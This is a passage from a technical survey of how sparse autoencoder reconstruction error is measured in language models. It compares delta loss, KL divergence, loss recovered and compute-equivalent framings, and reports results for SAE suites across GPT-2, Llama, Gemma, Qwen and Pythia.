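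Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, spliced SAEs into GPT-2 small, whose own loss on their texts was 3.139 nats. Three of their standard SAEs, from different layers, had about 70 active latents each:

| Layer | L0 | Delta loss | Perplexity factor | Share of the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 | 0.016 | 1.016 | 0.5% |
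| 6 | 69.4 | 0.144 | 1.155 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 | 1.224 | 6.4% |

Reporting the loss the SAE adds as a share of the model's total loss can make the increase look small. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would still have some of the 3.139 nats of loss. The added loss is a larger share of the part that training can reduce.

Delta loss depends only on the probabilities given to the token that actually followed, so it does not change if the spliced model rearranges the probabilities of the other tokens. Gains at some positions in the text also cancel losses at others, so a value near zero could mean that nothing changed or that a lot changed in both directions.

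### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. If P(v) is the original model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the spliced model's, then

KL = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

with the sum over all tokens in the vocabulary. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with original probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and splicing changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, delta loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.4 × ln 4 − 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.42 nats.

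The two measures are closely related. Let R(v) be the true frequency with which token v follows this context. The expected delta loss is Σ R(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v)), which is the same formula as KL with R in place of the first P. If the model's predictions matched the true frequencies, delta loss and KL would be equal on average. Otherwise they differ by

Δ − KL = Σ (R(v) − P(v)) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

This term is negative when splicing happens to raise the probability of tokens to which the original model gave too little. If it is negative enough, delta loss falls below zero and the spliced model predicts better than the original, even though its behaviour, as measured by KL, has changed.

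KL divergence also has limitations. It measures departure from the original model's output distribution, including that model's mistakes and its near-random preferences among unlikely tokens, and it is debatable whether an SAE needs to preserve all of that. And because KL depends only on the output, it is zero for two computations that reach the same probabilities by different routes.

### Loss recovered, and why it flatters

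Many papers convert delta loss to a percentage by comparing it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. The researcher sets the activation to zero (zero-ablation), measures the loss again, and calculates

loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_clean) / (L_zero − L_clean)

Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, including which tokens it has read, so the denominator is very large. For scale, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats.

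Suppose the clean loss is 2.0 and the zero-ablation loss is 12.0. With a spliced loss of 2.2, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/10, or 98 percent. Much worse SAEs also get high scores:

| Spliced loss | Loss recovered | Perplexity factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 99% | 1.11 |
| 2.2 | 98% | 1.22 |
| 3.0 | 90% | 2.72 |
| 4.0 | 80% | 7.39 |

An SAE that nearly triples the model's perplexity can still have a loss recovered of 90 percent. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where an SAE had a loss recovered of 94.5 percent but a delta loss of 0.389 nats, equivalent to a 48 percent increase in perplexity.

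The percentage also depends on the site. Zeroing one MLP's output raises the loss much less than zeroing the whole residual stream, so the denominator is smaller and the same delta loss gives a lower score. Using the mean activation instead of zero would also change the denominator. To work out delta loss from the percentage, a reader needs the clean loss and the baseline loss.

Gao and colleagues make this criticism of their own result. When they spliced their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, almost the same as in the example above. They put that number in a footnote and preferred to express the result in terms of compute. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

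### Converting loss into training compute

This comparison relies on a language model's loss falling predictably as training compute increases. Anyone who has trained a series of models with the same recipe can plot loss against compute, find the spliced loss on the curve, and read off the compute that would have produced it. Gao and colleagues had such a series for GPT-4.

A common form for the curve is L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and A and a are fitted constants. Write r = L_clean − E for the part of the model's loss that more training could still remove. Solving for the compute that gives a loss of L_clean + Δ, and dividing by the compute actually used, gives

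C_equivalent / C = (r / (r + Δ))^(1/a)

With illustrative values of a = 0.15 and a delta loss of 0.2 nats, the spliced model performs like one trained with 30 percent of the original compute if the original is weak (r = 1.0), but only 3.3 percent if it is strong (r = 0.3). The same 0.2 nats corresponds to a larger reduction in compute for the strong model because it needed much more compute to gain them. Raw delta loss does not reflect this difference, which is the main argument for converting it to compute.

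The conversion becomes less reliable as models grow. The curve flattens near E, so small errors in the estimate of E have large effects. If E is 0.05 nats higher than the researcher thinks, the weak model's result falls from 30 to 28 percent, but the strong model's falls from 3.3 to 2.0 percent. Most researchers who work with open models also don't have a series of models trained with the same recipe, so they have to use a curve from elsewhere.

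More seriously, the conversion relies on average loss. Much of ordinary text is easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, so a very capable model could lose most of its specialised abilities and still predict such text fairly well. A given rise in loss may therefore reflect more internal damage in a large model than in a small one. The spliced GPT-4 is also unlikely to behave like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, because it probably makes different mistakes despite having the same average loss. The 10 percent figure is still a better guide to the damage than 98.2 percent, because the lost 1.8 percent contains most of the improvement gained from the last 90 percent of the compute.

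### Why errors of equal length have different costs

If the error is small, its effect on the loss at one token is approximately

Δ ≈ −g·e + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The length of e does not determine either term. Suppose g is zero and the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An error of length 0.2 costs 0.2 nats in the first direction and 0.002 nats in the second, although its contribution to squared error is 0.04 in both cases.

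Within one family of SAEs, squared error and delta loss rise and fall together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them when they fixed the number of active latents and varied only the width. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs harmed GPT-2's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions. The power law also no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training.

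A reconstruction that points in the right direction but is too short does less damage than you would expect from its squared error, because transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer processes it. It still does some harm, because later layers add their outputs at the usual size, which is now too large relative to the shrunken stream.

The first principal component is another example. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, it is almost exactly the direction of the massive activations at the first token. A standard SAE reproduces this component faithfully, but one of Braun and colleagues' SAEs, trained partly on the model's output, reproduced it almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) and poorly everywhere else (0.262). To test whether this mattered, they replaced the component at the other positions with its value from unrelated text, and concluded that it has little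 functional importance there.

The approximation above breaks down for larger errors. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, gradually rotated activations in GPT-2 small while keeping their length constant. The model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. *Activation plateaus* (2025) describes the same pattern on the path from one input's activations to another's, where the output changes very little for most of the way but shifts suddenly somewhere in the middle. Two errors of the same length could therefore raise the prediction loss by very different amounts if only one moves the activations past the point where the output shifts.

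Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the model may be correcting errors, because it has to suppress the interference that superposition causes. Error correction would remove a small disturbance spread over many directions, but not one concentrated on a few features. They also allow for more mundane explanations, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on activations it never normally produces.

### SAE errors compared with random errors

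In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are in harmless or harmful directions. He used GPT-2 small and residual-stream SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained, with 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Gurnee replaced each activation x with a random point at the same distance ε from x as the reconstruction x̂, then compared the resulting KL with the KL from splicing in x̂. The test covered every layer and two million tokens of text.

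The residual-stream SAE reconstructions had a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random points, depending on the layer. Ideally, this ratio would be 1 or less. The rise in cross-entropy loss was also two to four times as large. Gurnee called these errors "pathological". For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was much closer to 1, between 0.9 and 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations. The gap remained after he corrected for the length of x̂, so shrinkage was not the cause. When he replaced the activation at a single token, the SAE's KL at that token was still more than twice the random one, so the gap did not come from small errors at many positions adding up in the same direction. The whole distribution had shifted, which ruled out a few outliers as the cause. But the results for individual tokens varied a lot. When he compared single reconstructions with 500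 random points each, many were about as harmful as the random points and many others were far worse. He found no link with how rare the token was.

A worrying interpretation of this result is that SAEs systematically miss parts of the activation that the model relies on, so that reducing squared error further might not make them more faithful. A fairly benign one is that an SAE has found the right features but gets their strengths slightly wrong. Its errors then lie along directions that later layers read. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular one of these, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04, so random errors affect the model unusually little and make the SAE look bad by comparison.

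Deciding between them requires a fairer random error. Gurnee's random points were isotropic, meaning that all directions were equally likely, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel accounted for this, although they did not test SAE errors. They drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and pushed real activations towards these random ones. Pushing towards another real activation instead changed the output sooner, which they took as a sign that real feature directions are special.

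Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that design. The direction from the original activation x to a target t is t − x, which contains −x. Moving in that direction partly erases the original activation, which was much more damaging than adding something unrelated. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report saying that he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

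Lee and Heimersheim call the baseline that closed most of Gurnee's gap "cov-random mixture". They draw two random activations, a and b, from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. They then move the original activation, x, in the direction a − b by the length of the SAE error. The mean cancels in the subtraction, so a − b is a random direction that tends to lie along the dimensions in which real activations vary most. A second version, which uses two real activations from unrelated text, gave very similar results.

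Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's finding with isotropic errors. But when they used the new baseline at layer 6, SAEs across a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL as the random errors. The match was looser at other layers, and they say the differences between layers remain unexplained. Their comparison uses averages, and they note that the pattern was less clear in the individual cases they examined.

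So at layer 6, an SAE error does about as much damage as a typical difference between two activations, scaled to the same length. This removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't change the delta loss they cause. It also suggests that e affects the output much as real content would, whereas ignorable noise would barely change it.

### Training on the model's output

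If squared error is a poor guide to what the model needs, one could train the SAE on the model's output instead. Braun and colleagues do this in what they call end-to-end training. They splice the SAE into the model during training, keep the model's weights frozen, and minimise

KL + λS(z)

where S(z) is the usual L1 sparsity penalty. This loss has no term for reconstructing x. That creates a risk, since the SAE could learn to produce the right output by a route the original model never takes. To discourage this, a second version adds the squared difference between the original and the spliced model's activations in all the layers after the SAE.

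Both versions of the end-to-end SAE had less than 45 percent of the standard SAE's delta loss at the same L0. In layer 6, for example, a standard SAE with an L0 of 43 had a delta loss of 0.228, compared with 0.099 for an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 40. Giving the standard SAE a wider dictionary or twice as much training data made no noticeable difference. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

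Squared error, however, became much worse. Braun and colleagues compared three layer-6 SAEs with similar delta losses and measured the length of x̂ as a fraction of the length of x, excluding the first token. The last column follows from their numbers. If x̂ is r times as long as x, the error is at least |1 − r| times as long as x, whichever way x̂ points, so the average of ‖e‖²/‖x‖² is at least (1 − r̄)², where r̄ is the average r.

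| Training | L0 | Delta loss | Length of x̂ ÷ length of x | Lowest possible ‖e‖²/‖x‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 0.144 | 0.92 | 0.6% |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.145 | 0.31 | 48% |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 | 0.56 | 19% |

The end-to-end SAE loses at least 48 percent of the activation's squared length but harms the model's predictions no more than the standard SAE does. The model renormalises the residual stream, which explains only part of this result, because the direction of x̂ was also less accurate.

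The model may not compute its answer in the usual way even when the delta loss is low. With the plain end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers were much further from the original ones than with the standard SAE. Two training runs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, so there seem to be many ways to get the output right. With the extra term added, activations in later layers were about as close to the original ones as with the standard SAE, and the latents were similar between seeds.

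The cost of end-to-end training has kept it from becoming standard. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit is available at the end of ordinary training. He trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M on squared error, then switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens:

½ (MSE + α·KL), with α = MSE/KL

The scaling factor α is necessary because squared error and KL can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Karvonen recalculates it for every batch, and the optimiser treats it as a constant, so a step that lowers KL by 1 percent counts as much as one that lowers squared error by 1 percent.

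This short fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 percent of the delta loss. It matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels and took about half the time, though it did worse with only 20 active latents. When Karvonen dropped the squared-error term and fine-tuned on KL alone, the language model's loss was virtually the same, but the squared reconstruction error was significantly worse.

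McDougall and colleagues use the same method for a few of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, with a weight β on the KL term:

(MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β)

Setting β to 1 gives Karvonen's loss, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

Karvonen's other experiments suggest that fine-tuning corrects a systematic bias in the SAE's output, x̂. Adding a small linear correction to the output of an unchanged SAE recovered about 60 percent as much loss as fine-tuning did. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, the smallest he tried, gave more than half of the full benefit. Combining methods added little, so they all seem to repair the same fault. Such a simple correction could hardly supply thousands of missing features, so some of a standard SAE's delta loss probably comes from this bias and the rest from content that the latents fail to represent. But 50 to 80 percent of the delta loss remained after fine-tuning.

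Lower loss also did not reliably give better latents. On SAEBench, fine-tuning improved some scores and worsened others. SAEs that Karvonen trained end-to-end from the start reached a similar loss to standard SAEs that he fine-tuned, but did notably worse on several tests. He leaves open the possibility that the end-to-end latents are closer to what the model uses and that the tests favour latents that are easy for people to interpret.

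### Reconstructions that predict better than the original

Unlike the SAEs in the results so far, Zeng and colleagues' ScopeSAE improves the predictions of the model it is spliced into, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active latents, its delta loss is −0.20 nats, which is an 18 percent reduction in perplexity, and its loss recovered is 103 percent.

A ScopeSAE can use a different layer for each token, whereas an ordinary SAE is tied to one layer. For each token, Zeng and colleagues multiply the activation at each layer from 3 to 11 by the gradient of the next token's log-probability. The product estimates how much that log-probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. They normalise these scores and select the layer with the highest score. They then train a single TopK SAE on the selected activations. During splicing, the SAE's output replaces only the selected activation of each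 token.

This procedure uses the actual next token to select the layer, which could leak the answer. Zeng and colleagues tested this by retraining with the model's top prediction in place of the actual token, and delta loss was still −0.21. Ordinary TopK SAEs had a positive delta loss at all 16 layers of the model. So did a combination that used the ScopeSAE selection rule but sent each activation to the ordinary SAE for its layer.

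The gain comes from tokens where the original model's top guess was already correct. Delta loss was −0.44 on those tokens and +0.14 on the rest. The SAE seems to make the model more confident in its top guess, which lowers the average loss if that guess is right often enough.

Splicing in an SAE can lower the loss without adding any information, just by adjusting the model's confidence. Suppose a model always gives its top guess a probability of 0.5 but is right 60 percent of the time. Splicing raises that probability to 0.6 and scales down the other tokens' combined probability from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss falls by ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 nats, when the guess is right, and rises by ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22 nats, when it is wrong. The average change is −0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.22, or about −0.02 nats. KL is about +0.02 nats, since the distribution has moved away from the original one.

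Zeng and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the SAE filters out parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. They split the error e into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the first part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.11 nats, so the SAE does lose some useful information. Adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33 nats. By definition, a small change perpendicular to the gradient has no effect on the prediction at that token. The 0.33-nat increase must therefore come from the size of the change or from its effects on later tokens, so this part of the error does affect prediction.

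By other measures, ScopeSAE is less faithful than an ordinary SAE. Its normalised squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE at layer 11, and its KL is more than four times as high:

| SAE | Delta loss | KL |
|---|---|---|
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | 109 |
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 |

The KL values are apparently so large because they are sums over whole sequences. If so, at 512 tokens per sequence, they come to about 0.21, 0.97 and 0.19 nats per token. Even the ordinary TopK SAE would then change the model's predictions about twice as much as one would infer from its delta loss, with gains on some tokens offsetting some of the harm on others.

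Zeng and colleagues interpret ScopeSAE's high KL as a result of sharper predictions, and the split between correct and incorrect predictions supports this interpretation. But explaining what the original model does requires a reconstruction that also preserves its uncertainty. When they fine-tuned only the decoder on squared error plus KL (last row of the table), the improvement in loss over the original model disappeared. The fine-tuned SAE reproduces the original model's predictions far more closely than it did before fine-tuning, but its delta loss is worse.

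## Reported errors for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT models, and what can be compared

Several groups have released suites of SAEs, which are sets that cover many layers of one or more language models. The table lists five suites with residual-stream SAEs for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2 models, based on their developers' descriptions. The newest is *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). Dashes mark missing information.

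| Suite | Models | Layers | Widths | L0 | Training text | Variance measure | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | 32K, 128K | 50 | SlimPajama | error ÷ squared length | curves; 0.162 in layer 15 |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | all in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | 16K to 1M | several per layer | Gemma 1 pretraining mix | FVU | curves |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | all | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 | Gemma 3 pretraining mix | FVU | compared by site |
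| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all | 32K to 128K | 50, 100 | in-house pretraining data | — | — |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 small | includes layer 8 | 32K, 128K | 32 | — | normalised MSE, after normalising each token | — |

The developers use three different denominators for the variance measure, and the delta losses for Llama and Gemma are mostly shown as curves in plots. The Qwen Team's training details include widths, sparsity levels and a filter for extreme activations, but the team reports no FVU or delta loss.

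The Gemma and Qwen suites also use company-owned text, so outsiders cannot test them on new samples from the same source. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another suite for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which uses the open FineWeb-Edu dataset to make the work easier to reproduce. This suite differs from *Qwen-Scope* in its training text, its activation function and the models it covers, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

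### The five suites on the same text

Delisle and Tan fill many of the gaps by running SAEs from all five suites on WikiText-103, in passages of 128 tokens. The table gives their results for layers at or near the middle of each model, except for GPT-2, for which they tested only layer 8 of 12. The fourth column gives the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

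| Suite and model | Layer | Width | Width ÷ dimension | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope*, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32K | 8 | 32 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| *Llama Scope*, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 128K | 32 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 16K | 7 | 42 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 64K | 28 | 38 | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 16K | 5 | 35 | 24.9% | 38.6% |
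| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 128K | 37 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| *Gemma Scope 2*, Gemma-3-1B | 13 | 16K | 14 | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| *Gemma Scope 2*, Gemma-3-1B | 13 | 64K | 57 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-8B, without extreme tokens | 18 | 64K | 16 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-8B, without extreme tokens | 18 | 64K | 16 | 100 | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| OpenAI, GPT-2, each token normalised | 8 | 32K | 43 | 32 | 17.7% | 18.2% |
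| OpenAI, GPT-2, each token normalised | 8 | 128K | 171 | 32 | 14.6% | 15.1% |

The worst Llama SAE in the table has more than three times the total FVU of the best Gemma 3 SAE, but the ratio for content FVU is about 1.5. GPT-2 has the lowest content FVU, but the better of its two SAEs has 171 latents per dimension, three times as many as the widest SAE for any other model in the table, and the normalisation changes what the score measures.

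The wider Llama SAE and the wider SAE for Gemma-2-2B are the most closely matched pair. Both are in the middle of the model, with about 30 latents per dimension and between 35 and 38 active latents. Their content FVUs are 32.5 percent for Llama and 26.5 percent for Gemma. This gap may not mean that Llama activations are harder to reconstruct, because the Llama SAE had fewer active latents than intended. After training with TopK, He and colleagues replaced the fixed number of active latents with a threshold, chosen so that 50 latents are active on average on their training text. On the WikiText passages, only 29 to 35 latents passed it. The length of the passages may be part of the reason, because L0 rose from 50 to 55 when He and colleagues tested the SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens. The squared error on the last 1,024 tokens of those documents was 12 percent higher than on the training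 data.

Reconstruction error also depends heavily on the training text. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs for layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B on only five million tokens of WikiText. These SAEs have 14,336 latents, 64 of them active, and their content FVU on WikiText is 21.7 percent. A *Gemma Scope* SAE for the same layer has nine times as many latents, 110 of them active, and was trained on eight billion tokens, but its content FVU on WikiText is 22.7 percent. Only the first score includes special tokens, which may explain some of this. Still, a small SAE trained on text like the test text can apparently match a much larger general one, so a suite's score on WikiText partly reflects how much its training text resembled Wikipedia.

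### A Llama layer before and after instruction tuning

He and colleagues also tested their SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They fed it about 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and spliced in 64 SAEs, one at a time. They saw no significant rise in delta loss or L0 compared with the base model, except in the last layer.

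In layer 15, the SAE with 128K latents raised the loss less in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, although L0 was the same:

| Model | Text | Delta loss | Perplexity factor | Share of the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SlimPajama | 0.162 | 1.18 | roughly 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildChat | 0.090 | 1.09 | — |

The share in the first row is rough because it uses a loss of 2.725 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for the base model on WikiText, not on SlimPajama. No comparable loss is available for the second row. If the instruction-tuned model's loss on the chats were about 1.5 nats, an increase of 0.090 nats would also be 6 percent of it. A lower loss, which is quite possible because chatbot answers tend to be easy to predict, would make the share higher than the base model's.

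He et al. attribute the smaller number to the task, which they think is more robust to the errors an SAE introduces, rather than to the SAE fitting the instruction-tuned model better. Delta loss depends on both the size of the error and how easily an error changes the prediction. Suppose that splicing multiplies the odds of the correct token by 0.61. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the probability falls to 0.38 and the loss rises by 0.28 nats. If the model gave it 0.95, the probability falls to 0.92 and the loss rises by 0.03 nats, about a ninth as much.

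The model and the text both changed between the two rows, so the difference cannot be attributed to either alone. Running both models on both texts would separate the two effects, and measuring FVU as well would show whether the reconstruction itself had improved.

Lieberum and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Gemma 2 9B, changing only the SAE while keeping the model and text fixed. The text was 1,024 answers written by the instruction-tuned model. They compared SAEs trained on the base model's activations with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model's activations, using pretraining documents formatted as chats for the latter. The base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model did.

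The gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. A base SAE would miss those new features, which would raise FVU but barely change delta loss. If they are right, delta loss is the wrong way to measure what instruction tuning added. They also found that rescaling the instruction-tuned activations to match the average size of the base model's activations did not help.

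Splicing in a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss on the users' prompts, as opposed to the model's answers. Lieberum and colleagues explain that instruction tuning trains a model to give good answers, not to predict what users will type, so it need not predict prompts well. Low or negative delta loss on prompts is therefore poor evidence of a good reconstruction.

For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models' answers to prompts from two public chat collections. Because each fine-tuned SAE starts from a base SAE, researchers can compare the two latent by latent, which would be much harder if the SAEs had been trained separately.

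### Gemma's error by site, position and kind of text

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss for each Gemma 2 model on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. As in Gemma 3, delta loss was higher for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP and attention SAEs with roughly the same FVU, probably because a single MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

SAEs with equal FVUs can harm the model by different amounts if they are at different sites. As a rough example, suppose the output of one MLP has 2 percent of the variance of the residual stream. At an FVU of 0.2, an SAE on the MLP output leaves out variance equal to 0.4 percent of the stream's, while an SAE on the stream itself leaves out 20 percent, or 50 times as much.

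He et al. found the opposite pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Their residual-stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on sparsity, explained variance and delta loss. The explained variance result may be partly due to their denominator, which raises an SAE's score for reproducing the mean activation, but that would not explain the delta loss result. They conjecture that many features are spread over several layers, so each layer's output contains only a faint part of a feature, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Gemma 2 also normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, whereas Llama does not. Nobody has tested whether either difference is responsible, so the finding for Gemma may not hold for every family.

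Error also depends on the position of a token in the text. Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction loss by position for SAEs with 131K latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites it was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the sites differed:

- For residual-stream SAEs it kept rising, and levelled off gradually.
- For attention SAEs it also kept rising, but was nearly flat after about 100 tokens.
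- For MLP SAEs it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

They speculate that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, whereas MLP layers do much of their processing on short phrases. Another probable reason for the very low error at the start is that an activation that depends on only two or three tokens cannot take many different values. Other layers, widths and sparsity levels gave similar curves. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend, though it seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, especially in the residual stream.

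This means the length of the test passages matters even without massive activations. The early positions, which are easy to reconstruct, make up a much larger share of a 128-token passage than of a 1,024-token one, so the same SAE should look better on shorter passages.

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The SAEs did best on DeepMind's mathematics dataset, a set of automatically generated exercises, and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. The researchers think the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and Europarl is hard because the SAEs were trained mostly on English.

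Both explanations are plausible, but delta loss alone cannot confirm them. As with the Llama chats, a reconstruction error raises the loss only slightly when the model's predictions are confident, and exercises that follow a template are easy to predict. The high delta loss on Europarl could mean that the SAEs lack latents for French or Finnish words, or that Gemma's predictions are less certain in those languages and more easily changed by errors. Content FVU for each language would help distinguish these two possibilities.

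### One recipe across model families

Comparisons between suites mix differences between the models with differences in how the SAEs were trained. Delisle and Tan avoid this by using the same recipe, with 64 active latents, for every model. They measured FVU, then spliced one SAE into the middle layer of each model and measured the loss on 256 passages. The last column gives the delta loss with PC1 bypass, where the SAE does not have to reconstruct the first principal component.

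| Model | Model's own loss | Delta loss | Share of the model's loss | Delta loss with PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 2.0% | 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.4% | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 8.0% | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 3.3% | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 4.6% | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 2.9% | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.8% | 0.078 |

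With the same SAE training recipe, the delta losses for the Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 models are within 0.01 nats of one another. Qwen's is somewhat higher with ordinary SAEs, but it is the lowest in the table when PC1 bypasses the SAE. Qwen's extra loss therefore seems to come from massive activations interfering with SAE training, rather than from content that is harder to represent sparsely. On a smaller set of passages, the bypass lowered the spliced Qwen model's loss by an average of 0.043 nats over three training runs, so the improvement is not specific to one run.

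The largest difference in the table is between two models in the same family. The delta loss for Pythia-6.9B is more than twice that for Pythia-1.4B, although they share an architecture and training data. A model's family is evidently a weak predictor of how well an SAE will work on it.

Nats per token are not strictly comparable between families, because each family divides text into tokens differently. The effect is small here, since the same passages gave 17,558 predictions for GPT-2 and 18,097 for the Gemma models, a difference of 3 percent. The results come from one SAE and about 18,000 predictions per model, so gaps of a few thousandths of a nat are not meaningful.

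A second comparison comes from research on a different question. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, investigate why different models represent the same things in similar ways. As part of this, they trained TopK SAEs of the same width and sparsity on many models, including two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. These are their errors with 16,384 latents and 64 active ones, for three collections of image captions:

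| Model | COCO | CC3M | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.219 | 0.318 | 0.224 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.230 | 0.320 | 0.230 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.226 | 0.275 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.223 | 0.285 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.243 | 0.273 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.235 | 0.274 | 0.208 |

The ranking of the families depends on the text, even with the recipe fixed. On COCO, the Gemma and Llama models have nearly the same error, and the Qwen models have about 6 percent more. On CC3M, the Gemma models have 14 percent more error than the Llama models, and the Qwen models have the least. The Gemma models also have the most error on Visual Genome, but by a smaller margin. Every model in the table has more error on CC3M than on COCO, and for the Gemma models the increase is far larger than any gap between families on COCO.

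These numbers are not comparable with the FVUs above, because the SAEs of Bangachev and colleagues reconstruct one vector per caption instead of one per token. To get that vector, they averaged the middle layer's residual stream over all the caption's tokens and scaled the result to length one. Averaging removes much of what distinguishes one token from the next. If the average includes a first token with massive activations, that token could also dominate it. For example, if its activation vector were 100 times as long as each of the others, it would contribute about nine times as much as the other 11 tokens of a 12-token caption combined, even if those 11 vectors all pointed in the same direction.

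It is also unclear how they calculated the error. The appendix lists these results as "residuals", with no formula next to them. If 0.225 is the average length of the reconstruction error, about 5 percent of the squared length of the activation is missing. If it is the average squared length, 22.5 percent is missing. The models would probably rank much the same either way.

### Differences in activation scale

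Raw squared error is even less suitable for comparing families, because their activations differ so much in size. For three models, Delisle and Tan give the mean squared error outside PC1 separately for extreme and ordinary tokens. Averaging the two and dividing by content FVU gives the variance outside PC1, and dividing that by the share of variance outside PC1 gives the total variance:

| Model | Mean squared error outside PC1 | Content FVU | Variance outside PC1 | Total variance |
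|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 379 | 22.7% | 1,700 | 44,000 |
| GPT-2 | 571 | 14.1% | 4,100 | 129,000 |
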